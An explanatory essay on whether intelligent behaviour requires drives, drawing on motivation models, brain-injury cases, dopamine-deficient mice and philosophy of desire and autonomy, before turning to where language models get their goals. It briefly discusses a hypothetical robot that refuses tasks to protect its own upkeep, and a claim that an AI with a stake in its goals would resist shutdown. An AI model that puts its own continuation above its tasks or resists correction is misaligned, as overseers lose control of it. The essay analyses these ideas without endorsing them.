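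Another objection was that food injected straight into a vein reduces an animal's need but does not reward it. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the brain can't wait for digestion, so it estimates the value of food and drink from their taste and smell. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and introduced a new one. For one group, the new key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals pecked it more and more until they had drunk enough. For the other group, it sent the same amount of water directly to the stomach, and the animals never pecked it regularly. But water that went to the stomach still quenched thirst. When other animals received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, however much of it they had tasted.

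An agent with drives therefore pursues an estimate of what it needs, and it can be wrong about what is good for it. Saccharin tastes as though it contains energy, and animals seek it although it provides none. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward. In the worked example, a bonus of 5 would raise the reward at level 10 from −4 to 1, and the animal would keep eating when it was already full. Their simulated agent also overate and settled above its set point.

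The simulated agents also show that a system can have a drive without having anything at stake. Keramati and Gutkin chose their set points, and a program does not starve if its energy variable stays at 4. The formula could work the same way in a living animal, for which the variable does matter. It is uncertain whether brains compute anything like it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which applies the theory to the appetite for salt, treats how to observe the drive function as an open problem. Neural activity that varies with hunger could represent the state of the body without representing the drive.

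### Changing needs without relearning

An artificial network trained with fixed rewards has trouble when its priorities change. For example, a simulated animal rewarded only for food may learn to turn left, where the food is. If it then needs water, which is on the right, its training has to start again with different rewards. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, avoid this by giving the network its current motivation as an additional input. They use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates how much reward each action will lead to. During training, the network learns how the best action depends on both the situation and the motivation. Afterwards, changing the motivation input is enough to send the animal right instead of left, without changing the network's connections.

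AI systems lack intrinsic motivation, which makes flexible behaviour difficult for them, according to *Equipping artificial intelligence with motivation* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), an article about this work for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. The network does show that a signal for what matters at the moment is useful. But the signal is a number, and it would have the same effect whether it came from a sensor in an empty stomach or from an operator who typed it in. The flexibility comes from keeping knowledge of the world separate from present priorities, as the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins also proposes for intelligent machines. Those priorities could come from the system's own needs or from an instruction. The number could even stand for curiosity, which engineers sometimes imitate by rewarding a machine for finding something new.

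With this method, the network can respond only to the kinds of motivation it was trained on. If an animal trained with inputs for hunger and thirst became too cold, none of its inputs would represent the cold, and it would have to learn again. An animal that can predict the outcome of its actions and compare it with the state of its body can cope with more situations. In one version of Keramati and Gutkin's model, the agent does this by learning what each action brings and calculating the reward from its current needs.

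Shuvaev and colleagues also compared their network with the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the brain. Both contain one class of neurons that responds to positive rewards and another that responds to negative ones. Damage to the ventral pallidum and nearby regions can leave people with little motivation, and the abilities they keep are evidence of what motivation contributes.

### A patient who acted when others prompted him

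In *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) followed LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, for three years. His circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose, and he spent 15 days in a coma and woke with a syndrome called loss of psychic self-activation. He did not speak or begin any activity unless somebody stimulated him. He didn't complain about his condition, but when asked he agreed that he was ill and had problems with his voice, language and memory. Under direct questioning he said his mind felt completely empty. His voice was very quiet, but he could raise it for a while if someone asked him to.

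He could also take tests, although at four months he completed only some of them because he lacked initiative. The second column gives the average score of healthy people and the usual spread around it.

| Test | Expected score | 4 months | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (reasoning about visual patterns) | 100 ± 15 | not tested | 99 | 92 |
| Repeating digits in order | 6 ± 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
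| Delayed recall of words, without cues | 14 ± 1.5 | not tested | 5 | 3 |
| Delayed recall of words, with and without cues | 15 ± 1 | not tested | 14 | 14 |
| Naming words that begin with a given letter | 16 ± 5 | not tested | 3 | 9 |
| Categories completed in a card-sorting test | 5 ± 1 | not tested | 2 | 3 |
| Mattis scale (general mental ability) | 140 ± 4 | 111 | 124 | 127 |

His most striking result was a score of 99 on Raven's matrices. He started almost nothing by himself, but when an examiner gave him a problem, he could reason about patterns as well as the average person. He also remembered most of the words when given cues, though he recalled few without them.

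A lack of drive does not explain all his low scores. Between months 15 and 36, his ratings for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75%. By then he chose films to watch, went shopping regularly and reported having dreams again. But his recall without cues did not improve, and he still depended on others to plan anything complex. He therefore had a second disorder, of planning and mental control, which largely remained after much of his drive had returned. His word-finding and card-sorting improved a little, and the return of his drive may have helped.

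Riveros and colleagues compare LD with patients whose injuries were more limited. One had damage to the ventral pallidum on both sides of the brain, and had a disorder of behaviour but not of planning and control. Another had damage to the dorsal pallidum, just above it, and had trouble planning but still started things without prompting. A single disorder that varied in severity would not easily produce this pattern, so motivation and planning probably depend on partly separate circuits. But there are very few such patients, and LD's injury was widespread.

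Many other patients with brain injuries know what they want to do but cannot start. Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, report that such people often talk about their plans and goals. Reminders can get them started, although they often need more prompting to finish. These patients have a represented target but lack the step from that target to action. In a person, that step apparently needs more than a plan. A machine may not need a drive for it, because a programmer can write an instruction that makes a planning program carry out its plan once the plan is complete.

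The difficulty also appears outside formal tests. In *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues (2019) observed 14 patients with a form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly damages the frontal lobes. They furnished a room as a staff lounge, stocked it with food, drinks, magazines and music that each participant liked, encouraged people to make themselves at home, and filmed the first seven minutes. Healthy participants explored the room and then settled into some activity, whereas the patients were mostly inactive. Unlike a test question, the encouragement left participants to decide for themselves what to do. But the patients also did much worse on tests of general mental ability and had more trouble holding back unsuitable responses, so a lack of initiative is only part of the explanation.

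### Mice that starve beside food

Researchers can study the chemistry of motivation in animals through dopamine. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes mice that Zhou and Palmiter bred to lack an enzyme needed to make dopamine. The mice seem normal at birth, but they gradually move and eat less, and they die at about three weeks of age, starving even when they have food. L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, saves them. Restoring dopamine in the striatum to a tenth of its normal level is enough for them to eat normally.

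These mice may still want food, even though they die without treatment. Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017), in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, kept such mice alive into adulthood with L-DOPA injections, then stopped the injections and filmed them. Three days later, with hardly any dopamine left in their brains, the mice still started eating about as often as normal mice and spent about as long at it, but they ate significantly less. Fujita and colleagues conclude that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat.

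The experimenters counted any contact between the mouth and the food as eating, so the mice may have gone to the food and then eaten slowly or clumsily, which would make their problem partly one of movement. The mice have difficulty eating hard pellets, and the experimenters gave them a soft gel instead. The adult mice may also have adapted to life with little dopamine. Haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, stopped normal mice from eating altogether but had no significant effect on the mice without dopamine. Another study, *Reduced Cortical Pyramidal Neuron Membrane Excitability and Synaptic Function in Parkinsonian Mice*, notes that a lack of dopamine makes its receptors unusually sensitive.

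Dopamine-deficient mice show that an animal can starve even when it has food available and its body needs it. Something has to turn that need into enough eating, which normally requires dopamine. But dopamine also affects movement and learning, so the mice can't show what an animal would do if it lost only its desire for food.

### Sound reasoning and bad choices

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, have average intelligence and memory but make poor decisions in daily life, according to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*. Unlike LD, they are not inert, but they tend to neglect the long-term consequences of what they do.

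The neurologist Antonio Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out well or badly, the body reacts, for example with a faster heartbeat, and the brain stores a link between that kind of situation and that reaction. When a similar choice comes up, the link reactivates some of the emotion and steers the person towards or away from an option. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on knowledge that people can't put into words, the stored link often works without any new change in the body. Damasio thinks damage to the ventromedial area prevents patients from learning such links.

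Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues designed the Iowa gambling task to test the hypothesis. Players start with $2,000 of play money and draw 100 cards from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Each card from decks A and B wins $100, and each card from decks C and D wins $50. Some cards also carry a loss. Over ten cards from either A or B, the losses total $1,250, which leaves the player $250 worse off. Over ten cards from either C or D, they total $250, which leaves the player $250 ahead. Players don't know these wins and losses at the start.

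*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* reports that in the original experiments, healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients preferred the bad ones throughout. The experimenters also measured how well the players' skin conducted electricity, which rises with sweating and so reflects emotional arousal. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a review of research on the task, explains that the patients reacted to wins and losses when they happened, but did not develop a reaction, before drawing a card, that distinguished the bad decks from the good ones. In the terms of Keramati and Gutkin's model, the patients seem to receive the reward or punishment without attaching its value to the choice that leads to it.

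In the best-known criticism, published in 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued that healthy players consciously know enough about the decks to explain their good choices, so the task does not show that unconscious emotion guides them. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a review of the debate, adds other objections, including that it is unclear whether the emotions come before or after the choices. Healthy players also differ widely in their strategies, perhaps partly because of how the decks are designed. Deck B is bad, but nine of its ten cards win money without any loss, so a player who mainly dislikes frequent losses will find it attractive.

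Defenders reply that critics misread the hypothesis. Damasio argued that emotion contributes to conscious knowledge, so a player who can explain which decks are good may still have learned this with the help of emotion. He did not claim that somatic markers must be unconscious or that they replace reasoning. The reply is fair, but it makes the task less decisive, because good choices made with conscious knowledge then fit both views. The criticism also leaves the patients' difficulties in daily life unexplained. Something in their decision-making has failed that ordinary intelligence tests do not measure, whether or not it begins as a bodily reaction.

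Damasio's patients are better evidence that rational choice requires valuation than that it requires emotion, the claim they are often used to support. Valuation means giving possible outcomes the right weight when choosing. In people, emotion may well provide much of that weighting, whereas a chess program relies on its scores for positions.

### Abilities acquired before the loss

These cases separate abilities that usually occur together. LD could reason about patterns when he could hardly start anything. The patient with damage to the dorsal pallidum could start things but planned badly, and people with ventromedial damage can start things and reason well but still choose badly. This counts against the idea that intelligence requires an active drive whenever it is used. It also suggests that a person with little initiative can apply some of their intelligence to a goal that someone else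 gives them.

But LD is an imperfect comparison for a machine that has only supplied goals. Even at his worst he answered questions and attempted tests, so something moved him to cooperate. He also had a living body that regulated itself. Because he still had some drive, his case can show only how much reasoning can survive a severe loss of it, not a complete loss.

Strokes and lack of oxygen seldom damage only the circuits that a researcher wants to study, so other deficits also make it hard to tell what the loss of drive has caused. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, describe a patient who lost self-activation after a stroke. The patient also had trouble with planning and control, and produced false memories without meaning to deceive. If such a patient solves a problem badly, any of these deficits may be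 the cause.

A more serious limitation is that these patients acquired their abilities while they were still motivated. LD wanted things as a child, and he learned to talk, read and work in a kitchen long before his injury. His normal score on Raven's matrices at about 27 is therefore compatible with Hayes's theory, in which drives lead people to the experiences they learn from. All the evidence from adult patients is compatible with the view that intelligence needs drives to develop but not to operate.

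Damage early in life would be more informative, but in the known cases it didn't remove the patient's drives. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes GC, a patient with extensive early frontal damage who expressed pleasure, anger and playfulness and did not lack initiative. She kept some of her language and memory but had severe problems with abstraction and control. Her case shows that having drives is not enough for normal intelligence to develop, but it doesn't show whether intelligence could develop without them.

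Mice that cannot make dopamine come closer to showing what an animal could learn without drives, because they lack dopamine from birth. But they die at about three weeks without treatment, and treatment restores the dopamine whose absence researchers want to study. Any animal that lost its drives entirely would present the same problem, because it would stop feeding itself long before researchers could find out how much it could learn. An artificial system does not need to eat, so researchers can train one without drives and then test what it has learned.

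## Whether a decision can be one's own without desires

People might grant that a machine without drives can solve problems well, but still object that it only carries out orders and never decides anything. This objection mixes two questions. The first is whether anyone can decide to do something without a desire, and the second is what makes a decision self-determined, that is, one's own and not the result of an outside influence. A heroin addict who hates his addiction acts on a very strong desire when he takes the drug, yet he may sincerely say that he did not really want to take it. So even if every decision requires a desire, having one is not enough to make the decision one's own.

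### Does every decision need a desire?

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that decisions require desires. A person can learn by reasoning what is true and what will lead to what, but reasoning can't make any of the results attractive. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," he wrote. The biologist Daniel McShea gives an example in *Teleology*, a page on Duke University's website. A purely logical being is walking in the woods when a bear charges. The being works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but no fact about the bear implies that the being should mind, so it does nothing.

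Michael Smith gave the argument its best-known modern form in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987). It relies on a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs aim to fit the world. If someone believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none, the belief is at fault, and they normally give it up. Desires aim to change the world. The desire for milk survives the sight of the empty shelf and may send the person to the shop. Smith's argument then has three steps:

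1. Someone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. A state that the world has to fit is a desire.

Anyone who acts for a reason therefore has a desire. They also need a belief about how to satisfy it, since someone who wants milk won't go to a shop they think is shut.

The third step uses "desire" very broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers apply the word to states such as craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches and having a purpose in sneaking out to the shed, though it is controversial whether these are all the same kind of state. In Smith's sense, a person who dreads the dentist but goes anyway desires to go, and the desire requires neither a feeling nor a bodily need. Smith was writing about people, but a chess program's scores for positions function much like desires.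 So if the Humean theory is right, a machine that acts needs something that functions as a goal. It doesn't follow that the machine needs drives, or that the goal must come from the machine itself.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that a desire accompanies every intentional action, but he denied that the desire always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over people, while other desires result from reasoning. Suppose a woman who feels well learns that she will need a medicine next month, and orders it today. She need not feel any urge to order it. She sees that her future need gives her a reason to act now, and that judgement moves her. We can say that she wants to order it, but on Nagel's view we say so because the judgement has already moved her.

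Christine Korsgaard defended a Kantian version in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). She argued that being rational includes being moved by good reasons. People who are tired or upset sometimes accept an argument's premises but fail to draw its conclusion, and this doesn't show that reasoning cannot produce beliefs. Similarly, people's failure to act on a reason they accept doesn't show that reasoning cannot produce action.

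Humeans answer that the same judgement can move one person and fail to move another. Two patients may agree that they have every reason to order the medicine, but one of them is severely depressed and never does. Humeans explain the difference by a desire that the depressed patient lacks, perhaps a standing wish to stay well. Korsgaard can agree that the patient lacks something but deny that it is a desire, just as someone too tired to draw a conclusion may still have all the premises. Brain-injured patients who can describe their plans but cannot start on them can be explained equally well either way.

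The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith himself argued that a rational person who judges that she has reason to do something will come to want to do it. He still held that action needs a desire, but he gave up Hume's claim that reasoning cannot create one. The remaining dispute is partly about whether to use the word "desire" for whatever turns a judgement into action. Either way, action requires something more than a list of true statements.

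### McShea's argument about machines

McShea applies Hume's reasoning to computers in *Machine wanting* (2013). He argues that wants are physical states, not propositions, so no chain of logic can have a want as its conclusion. A machine that ran on pure logic would never want anything, and nothing would drive its behaviour the way wants drive deliberate human behaviour.

This is convincing about the being in the woods, but it rules out few real machines. A chess program doesn't have to infer that it should play the best-scoring move, because a programmer built that instruction in, much as natural selection built the fear of bears into people.

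McShea also proposes a physical theory of wanting. A homing torpedo travels through the sound spreading from its target ship. The sound can guide it from many starting points, and if the torpedo strays, the sound still surrounds it and steers it back. McShea thinks all goal-directed systems have this structure, in which a small thing moves within a larger field that directs it but leaves it some freedom to wander. A man on his way to post a letter may stop for the newspaper, take a phone call and drive round a closed road, but still end up at the post office. McShea suggests that his want is a large, slowly changing brain state that surrounds his quicker thoughts and keeps bringing them back to the letter.

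McShea concedes in *Machine wanting* that the containment could be virtual, in which case an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants. But he suspects that physical containment works better and that engineers may need new hardware for it. There is little evidence for such fields in the brain. In *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action*, McShea (2016) calls his strategy for investigating them "quite vague" and admits that he has no idea how to carry it out.

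Even if the theory is correct, we can't use it to tell whose goal a system is pursuing. McShea and Babcock's *Elusive but everywhere* extends the theory to falling rocks as well as migrating turtles. A torpedo's course also fits the theory very well, even though the navy chose the target.

### Endorsing the desires one acts on

Harry Frankfurt tried to explain what makes a decision one's own by looking at a person's attitude to their own desires. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, explains Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" with the case of Sharon, who enjoys smoking medical marijuana but thinks she would be a better mother if she gave it up. Her desire to smoke is a first-order desire, and her wish to be rid of it is a second-order desire, because its object is another desire. If she wants a particular desire to be the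 one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls that want a second-order volition.

He used the term "wanton" for a creature that has no second-order volitions. Its desires move it, and it does not care which of them wins. Frankfurt compared three drug addicts, all of whom take the drug because they crave it:

- The *unwilling addict* wants his desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins instead, he acts on a desire that he rejects.
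- The *wanton addict* has no preference about which of his desires moves him.
- The *willing addict* approves of his craving, and would try to restore it if it began to fade.

None of Frankfurt's three addicts could easily stop, but only the willing addict has made the craving his own. According to notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt denied that the other two have free will because the unwilling addict does not have the will he wants, and the wanton has no view about what his will should be.

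Frankfurt pointed out that a wanton can still reason well about how to get what he wants. He also counted animals and young children as wantons, so a hungry dog looking for meat would be one, even though its goal seems clearly its own. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the line between wantons and persons as a little arbitrary, since most of us would still call an adult without second-order volitions a person. Frankfurt's distinction is more useful for separating two kinds of ownership. The dog's hunger is its own because the dog needs food, while Sharon's resolution to stop is her own because she has considered her desires and taken a side.

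Gary Watson raised the main objection in "Free Agency" (1975), which is that a second-order desire is only one more desire, so it needs some special authority to represent the person. If a third-order desire has to endorse it, a fourth must endorse the third, and so on. Frankfurt had said in 1971 that a person can stop the series by making a decisive commitment. Watson replied that refusing to go further is arbitrary.

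Frankfurt later answered by comparing the person to someone checking a sum. They could repeat the calculation forever, but they can stop without being arbitrary once they have checked it, found no conflict and have no reason to expect one. A person can likewise stop examining a desire once no conflict or doubt remains. In 1992 Frankfurt added that the person must be satisfied with the result, which means only that they have no tendency to change their condition. This satisfaction is not a further desire, so it does not need to be endorsed in turn.

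This stops the regress, but the tendency to change can disappear for bad reasons, such as exhaustion or sedation. Peeters thinks satisfaction is too weak a test and conflicts with Frankfurt's own picture of a person as active. He also rejects Frankfurt's earlier version, in which a person makes a desire external by deciding against it. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance notices a spiteful wish to injure him. Frankfurt held that the man can disown the spite while he still feels it. Peeters asks whose spite it could then be.

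Frankfurt could answer that "his" has two senses. The spite is the man's in the sense that it occurs in his mind, but not in the narrower sense that he stands behind it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon says that Frankfurt sought this narrower sense in many of his articles and that it proved elusive. Frankfurt (2005) came to base more of his account on what people love and what they find reasonable. He thought these move people and also limit what they can bring themselves to do.

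The regress applies to machines too. An engineer could add a second program that approves or rejects the first one's goals, but the engineer would have written the standards that the second program applies. A third program would not help, because the engineer would have written its standards too.

### Where a desire came from

Historical accounts of autonomy add a condition about the person's past. Alfred Mele gives a well-known manipulation case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are equally gifted philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth cares about other things too and works less. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she examines her new values, she approves of them wholeheartedly.

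By Frankfurt's test, Beth's devotion is as much her own as Ann's is. Frankfurt accepted such results because he thought what matters is whether a person identifies with a desire, however they acquired it. Mele disagrees because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to judge and revise her own values, and her later approval of her devotion comes from the values they gave her.

John Christman proposed a test in 1991 that supports Mele's verdict. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it, provided nothing interfered with their ability to reflect. The old Beth would presumably have resisted the process that produced her new desires.

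Childhood is a problem for all such accounts, since parents shape a child's values long before the child can judge them. Mele's condition avoids this problem because a small child does not yet have the developed judgement that the brainwashers bypassed. But it places few requirements on where a person's first values come from.

That gap matters for machines. Training shapes an artificial network from the beginning, so it doesn't override any earlier values and is more like upbringing than like what happened to Beth. Her case is closer to developers later retraining a system that already assesses its own goals and would have rejected the change. It would then be odd to say that the system's original goals were its own merely because they came first. A historical account can identify some desires as intrusions, but explaining what makes other desires one's own requires another account.

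### Having something to lose

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo starts from the body instead. He takes the enactive approach, which explains thinking as an outgrowth of how living things keep themselves going. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* traces this approach to the biologist Humberto Maturana and the neuroscientist Francisco Varela, who coined the word "autopoiesis" for self-production. A cell's chemical processes, for example, make its parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and those parts keep the processes going.

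In 2005 Di Paolo noticed a tension in this arrangement. A cell must let in matter and energy to produce itself, but it must also keep things out to stay distinct from its surroundings. It therefore has to regulate what crosses its membrane according to its own condition and what is outside. Some things are good for the cell and others bad, even if no observer has set it a goal.

The arrangement is also precarious, because each part depends on the others and all of them depend on exchanges with their surroundings. A stone can last a million years without doing anything, but a cell that stops working falls apart. On Di Paolo's account, a system has concerns of its own only if its continued existence depends in this way on what it does.

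Di Paolo illustrates this with an imaginary robot. It keeps its skills only by using them, and they fade when it doesn't. Using them can make it overheat, so it also has to manage its temperature and energy, and it needs those same skills to restore them. Every task would therefore use up something the robot needs. Asked to do a job, it might begin to overheat and suggest leaving the job until tomorrow. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

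The refusal alone would prove little. A programmer could make an ordinary robot decline jobs whenever its temperature passed some limit, and it would say the same words with nothing at stake. For Di Paolo, the system must depend on its own activity to maintain itself, and present language models do not. A model does not build or repair itself by answering, and a wrong answer does not damage it, although developers may withdraw a model that answers badly.

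Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, starts from similar premises and draws the stronger conclusion that an AI system that is not an artificial organism is only a tool, and that its intelligence belongs to its creators. This is hard to accept about a chess program that beats the people who wrote it, because they chose its goal but could not have found its moves. Bruiger's argument is more convincing as a claim about whose purposes the program serves.

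People who knowingly act against their own survival are harder for the enactive account to explain. A hunger striker's protest is self-determined if anything is, and it may kill her. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) considers whether habits might form identities beyond the organism's. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama likewise base goals on the way learned patterns of perceiving and acting support one another, and explain error as a failure of coordination among those patterns. On such a view, the hunger striker may be sustaining a way of life that matters more to her than her body does.

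The extension makes the account more believable for people but weakens the case against machines. If a pattern of activity other than a metabolism can have something to lose, a software agent might have such a pattern too. Anyone claiming that it does would have to show that the pattern sustains itself and would not continue just as well if the agent acted differently.

### Two artificial animals

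Larissa Albantakis looks for ownership of a decision in how a system's parts affect one another. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes an experiment with "animats", simulated animals in a simple computer world. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat moves left or right beneath them. It has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain is a network of at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, each either on or off.

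The experimenters started 50 separate populations of animats whose brains had no connections. In each generation, animats that had caught and avoided the right blocks were more likely to leave offspring, and random mutations changed the wiring. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 populations had produced animats that never made a mistake.

The brains of these perfect animats varied in structure. Albantakis compares one of their brains, whose connections run only forwards from sensors through hidden elements to motors, with another in which two hidden elements also affect each other. The brains had feedback connections in 6 of the 13 successful populations.

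That much does not depend on any theory of selfhood. Animats with different wiring can perform equally well, and an observer who watches only their behaviour may not be able to tell which kind of brain produced it. The animats also needed very little internal description of their world. In a similar task, even animats with ten hidden elements held only about 0.6 bits of information about the relevant features beyond what their sensors registered at that moment. "Catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes their behaviour exactly, but it is the rule the experimenters used to select them, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the animats represent it.

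Albantakis also claims that only the animat with feedback contains a causally autonomous entity. She bases this on integrated information theory, which starts from how far the state of one part limits the possible past and future states of others. For example, an AND gate turns on only if both its inputs are on, so if the gate is on, only one of the four possible input states can have come before it, while if it is off, any of the other three could have.

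The theory then assigns a number, Φ, to a group of parts. Roughly, Φ is the information lost when one cuts the group in two at its weakest point. A network whose connections run only forwards has a Φ of zero, because at least one part is not constrained by the rest. When two elements constrain each other, Φ can be above zero, and Albantakis draws the boundary of an entity where Φ is highest. In her second animat, the entity is just the two hidden elements, without the sensors or motors. The first animat contains no such entity, only "a cascade of switches".

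The animats' behaviour cannot confirm this boundary because, as Albantakis grants, a forward-only network could in principle solve any task, given enough elements and time. A reader who doubts that Φ measures autonomy can therefore accept every result of the experiment and conclude only that one of the brains contains a feedback loop. If the theory is true, integration is necessary for goals that mean something to the system itself, but Albantakis thinks the animats are still a long way from having such goals.

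Feedback did have a practical benefit. When the task required more memory, with sizes 3 and 6 to catch and sizes 4 and 5 to avoid, evolution produced more integrated brains, which can do more with few elements and connections. That is a reason to expect integration in capable systems built under tight limits, whether or not it makes their goals their own.

### The same four cases

The most useful way to see where the accounts disagree is to apply them to the same cases. The table leaves out Albantakis's account because its result for each system depends on the details of that system's wiring.

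| Case | Does a desire move it, in Smith's broad sense? | Does it endorse the desire? (Frankfurt) | Is the desire's history acceptable? (Mele, Christman) | Does its existence depend on what it does? (Di Paolo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No | The question hardly applies, as it has no judgement to bypass | No |
| Unwilling addict | Yes | No | It depends on how the addiction began | Yes, though the drug may harm him |
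| Obedient servant who solves problems well | Yes | Yes, if he is committed to serving | Not if someone broke his will to make him obey | Yes |
| AI agent given a task | Yes, or something that works like one | Only if it can assess its goals and accepts this one | Disputed, since training gave it its first goals | No, for present systems |

The thermostat is the easiest case, since none of the accounts of ownership makes the set temperature its own.

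The example of the servant shows most clearly that someone can act intelligently without being self-determined. Two servants might be equally good at running a household, foreseeing the same shortages and finding the same ways round them. One chose the work, thinks it worthwhile and could leave. The other obeys because an earlier employer broke his will, and he hates his own obedience. Frankfurt and the historical theorists would call only the first servant's service self-determined, but both would do equally well on any test of problem-solving. Di Paolo's account distinguishes the two less clearly, since both are living beings with concerns of their own, though it does distinguish those concerns from the household tasks they perform.

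Something can also have concerns of its own without being intelligent. On the enactive account, even a bacterium has such concerns, though hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

An AI agent that books a journey may compare routes, notice a cancelled train and find another way, all for a goal its user typed in a minute earlier. If the agent doesn't count as self-determined, that is because of how it relates to the goal. The quality of its planning is a separate matter, which we can measure by whether the traveller arrives.

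Ownership may matter more for control. According to *Desire homuncularism*, an AI system that is indifferent to its goals seems more like a tool and easier to shut down, whereas one with "skin in the game" is more likely to fight for its goals. This claim fits Di Paolo's robot, which would put its own upkeep before its orders, but it fits Frankfurt's account less well, because a system could endorse being corrected.

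## Intelligent behaviour in systems whose goals come from people

Language models are the most capable systems so far that have never had hunger, fear or a body to look after. People can give them goals at several points.

### Where a goal can enter

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to find out why her software crashes and fix it. People have had four chances to give the system a goal.

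- *Text prediction.* In pretraining, the model goes through a huge body of text and estimates how likely each possible next token is, a token being a word or part of one. A training program then adjusts the model's connections to make the token that really came next more likely. The penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is about 2.3 if p was 10% and 0.7 if p was 50%. This stage adds knowledge, including knowledge of how people pursue goals. But a model fresh from pretraining may respond to the programmer with another request for help, because on web forums one question often follows another.
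- *Reward.* In later training, the model writes whole answers, and people, another model or an automatic check scores them. The training program makes high-scoring ways of answering more likely. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credits its flagship model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means fitting a model's behaviour to people's intentions. This stage adds habits, such as doing what a request asks and testing a repair before reporting it.
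- *Instruction.* The programmer's request describes a particular state to bring about, software that no longer crashes. It adds a specific target, which may be one that nobody thought of during training.
- *Surrounding program.* A model on its own writes a piece of text and stops. A program around it, called a harness, sends it a description of the situation, carries out the action it writes, returns the result and repeats this until the work is done. The harness adds persistence, and usually some memory.

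While the programmer is using the model, it normally receives no rewards and its connections stay fixed.

### Is predicting text a goal?

In a 2025 interview titled *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that language models don't have one. When Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." The tokens arrive in the same order however well the model predicts them.

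Sutton thinks that without a goal there is no right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can check its beliefs against what happens. He says a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen, and that an unexpected event does not change the model. Patel objects that a model working on a mathematical problem may notice that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton does not count this, because he thinks a system has made a real prediction only if it adjusts when the prediction fails.

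Patel then points out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answers that mathematics is different because the consequences of a mathematical step can be computed, whereas those of an action in the physical world have to be learned from experience. He says that systems working on mathematics "can have a goal to find the proof", and that somebody has in some way given them that goal.

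This large concession limits his objection to pretraining and leaves open that a language model can acquire a goal later. He is right about pretraining, since the text is fixed before the model sees it. But a model in a harness does change the world, because its repair determines whether the programmer's software stops crashing. It also passes the test Sutton proposed in 2016, because when an agent tries a second repair after its first one fails, the easiest way to understand its behaviour is through the outcome it is working towards.

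Sutton does not require the goal to be the system's own either. He tells Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. For a chess program it is winning, and for a squirrel it may involve nuts. His remaining complaint is that language models don't keep learning from what happens while people use them. That could be a serious weakness, but a system could have it whether its goals came from people or were its own.

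Patel also asks how a system could work towards a goal as distant as selling a company ten years after founding it. Sutton's answer is temporal-difference learning, in which the system learns to predict how well things will turn out and treats a rise in that prediction as a reward. If capturing a piece raises a chess program's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the rise immediately reinforces the capture. A system given one goal can therefore learn many intermediate steps towards it without the designer having to list them. Minai's robot waiter could form its sub-goals this way.

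### A map without drives

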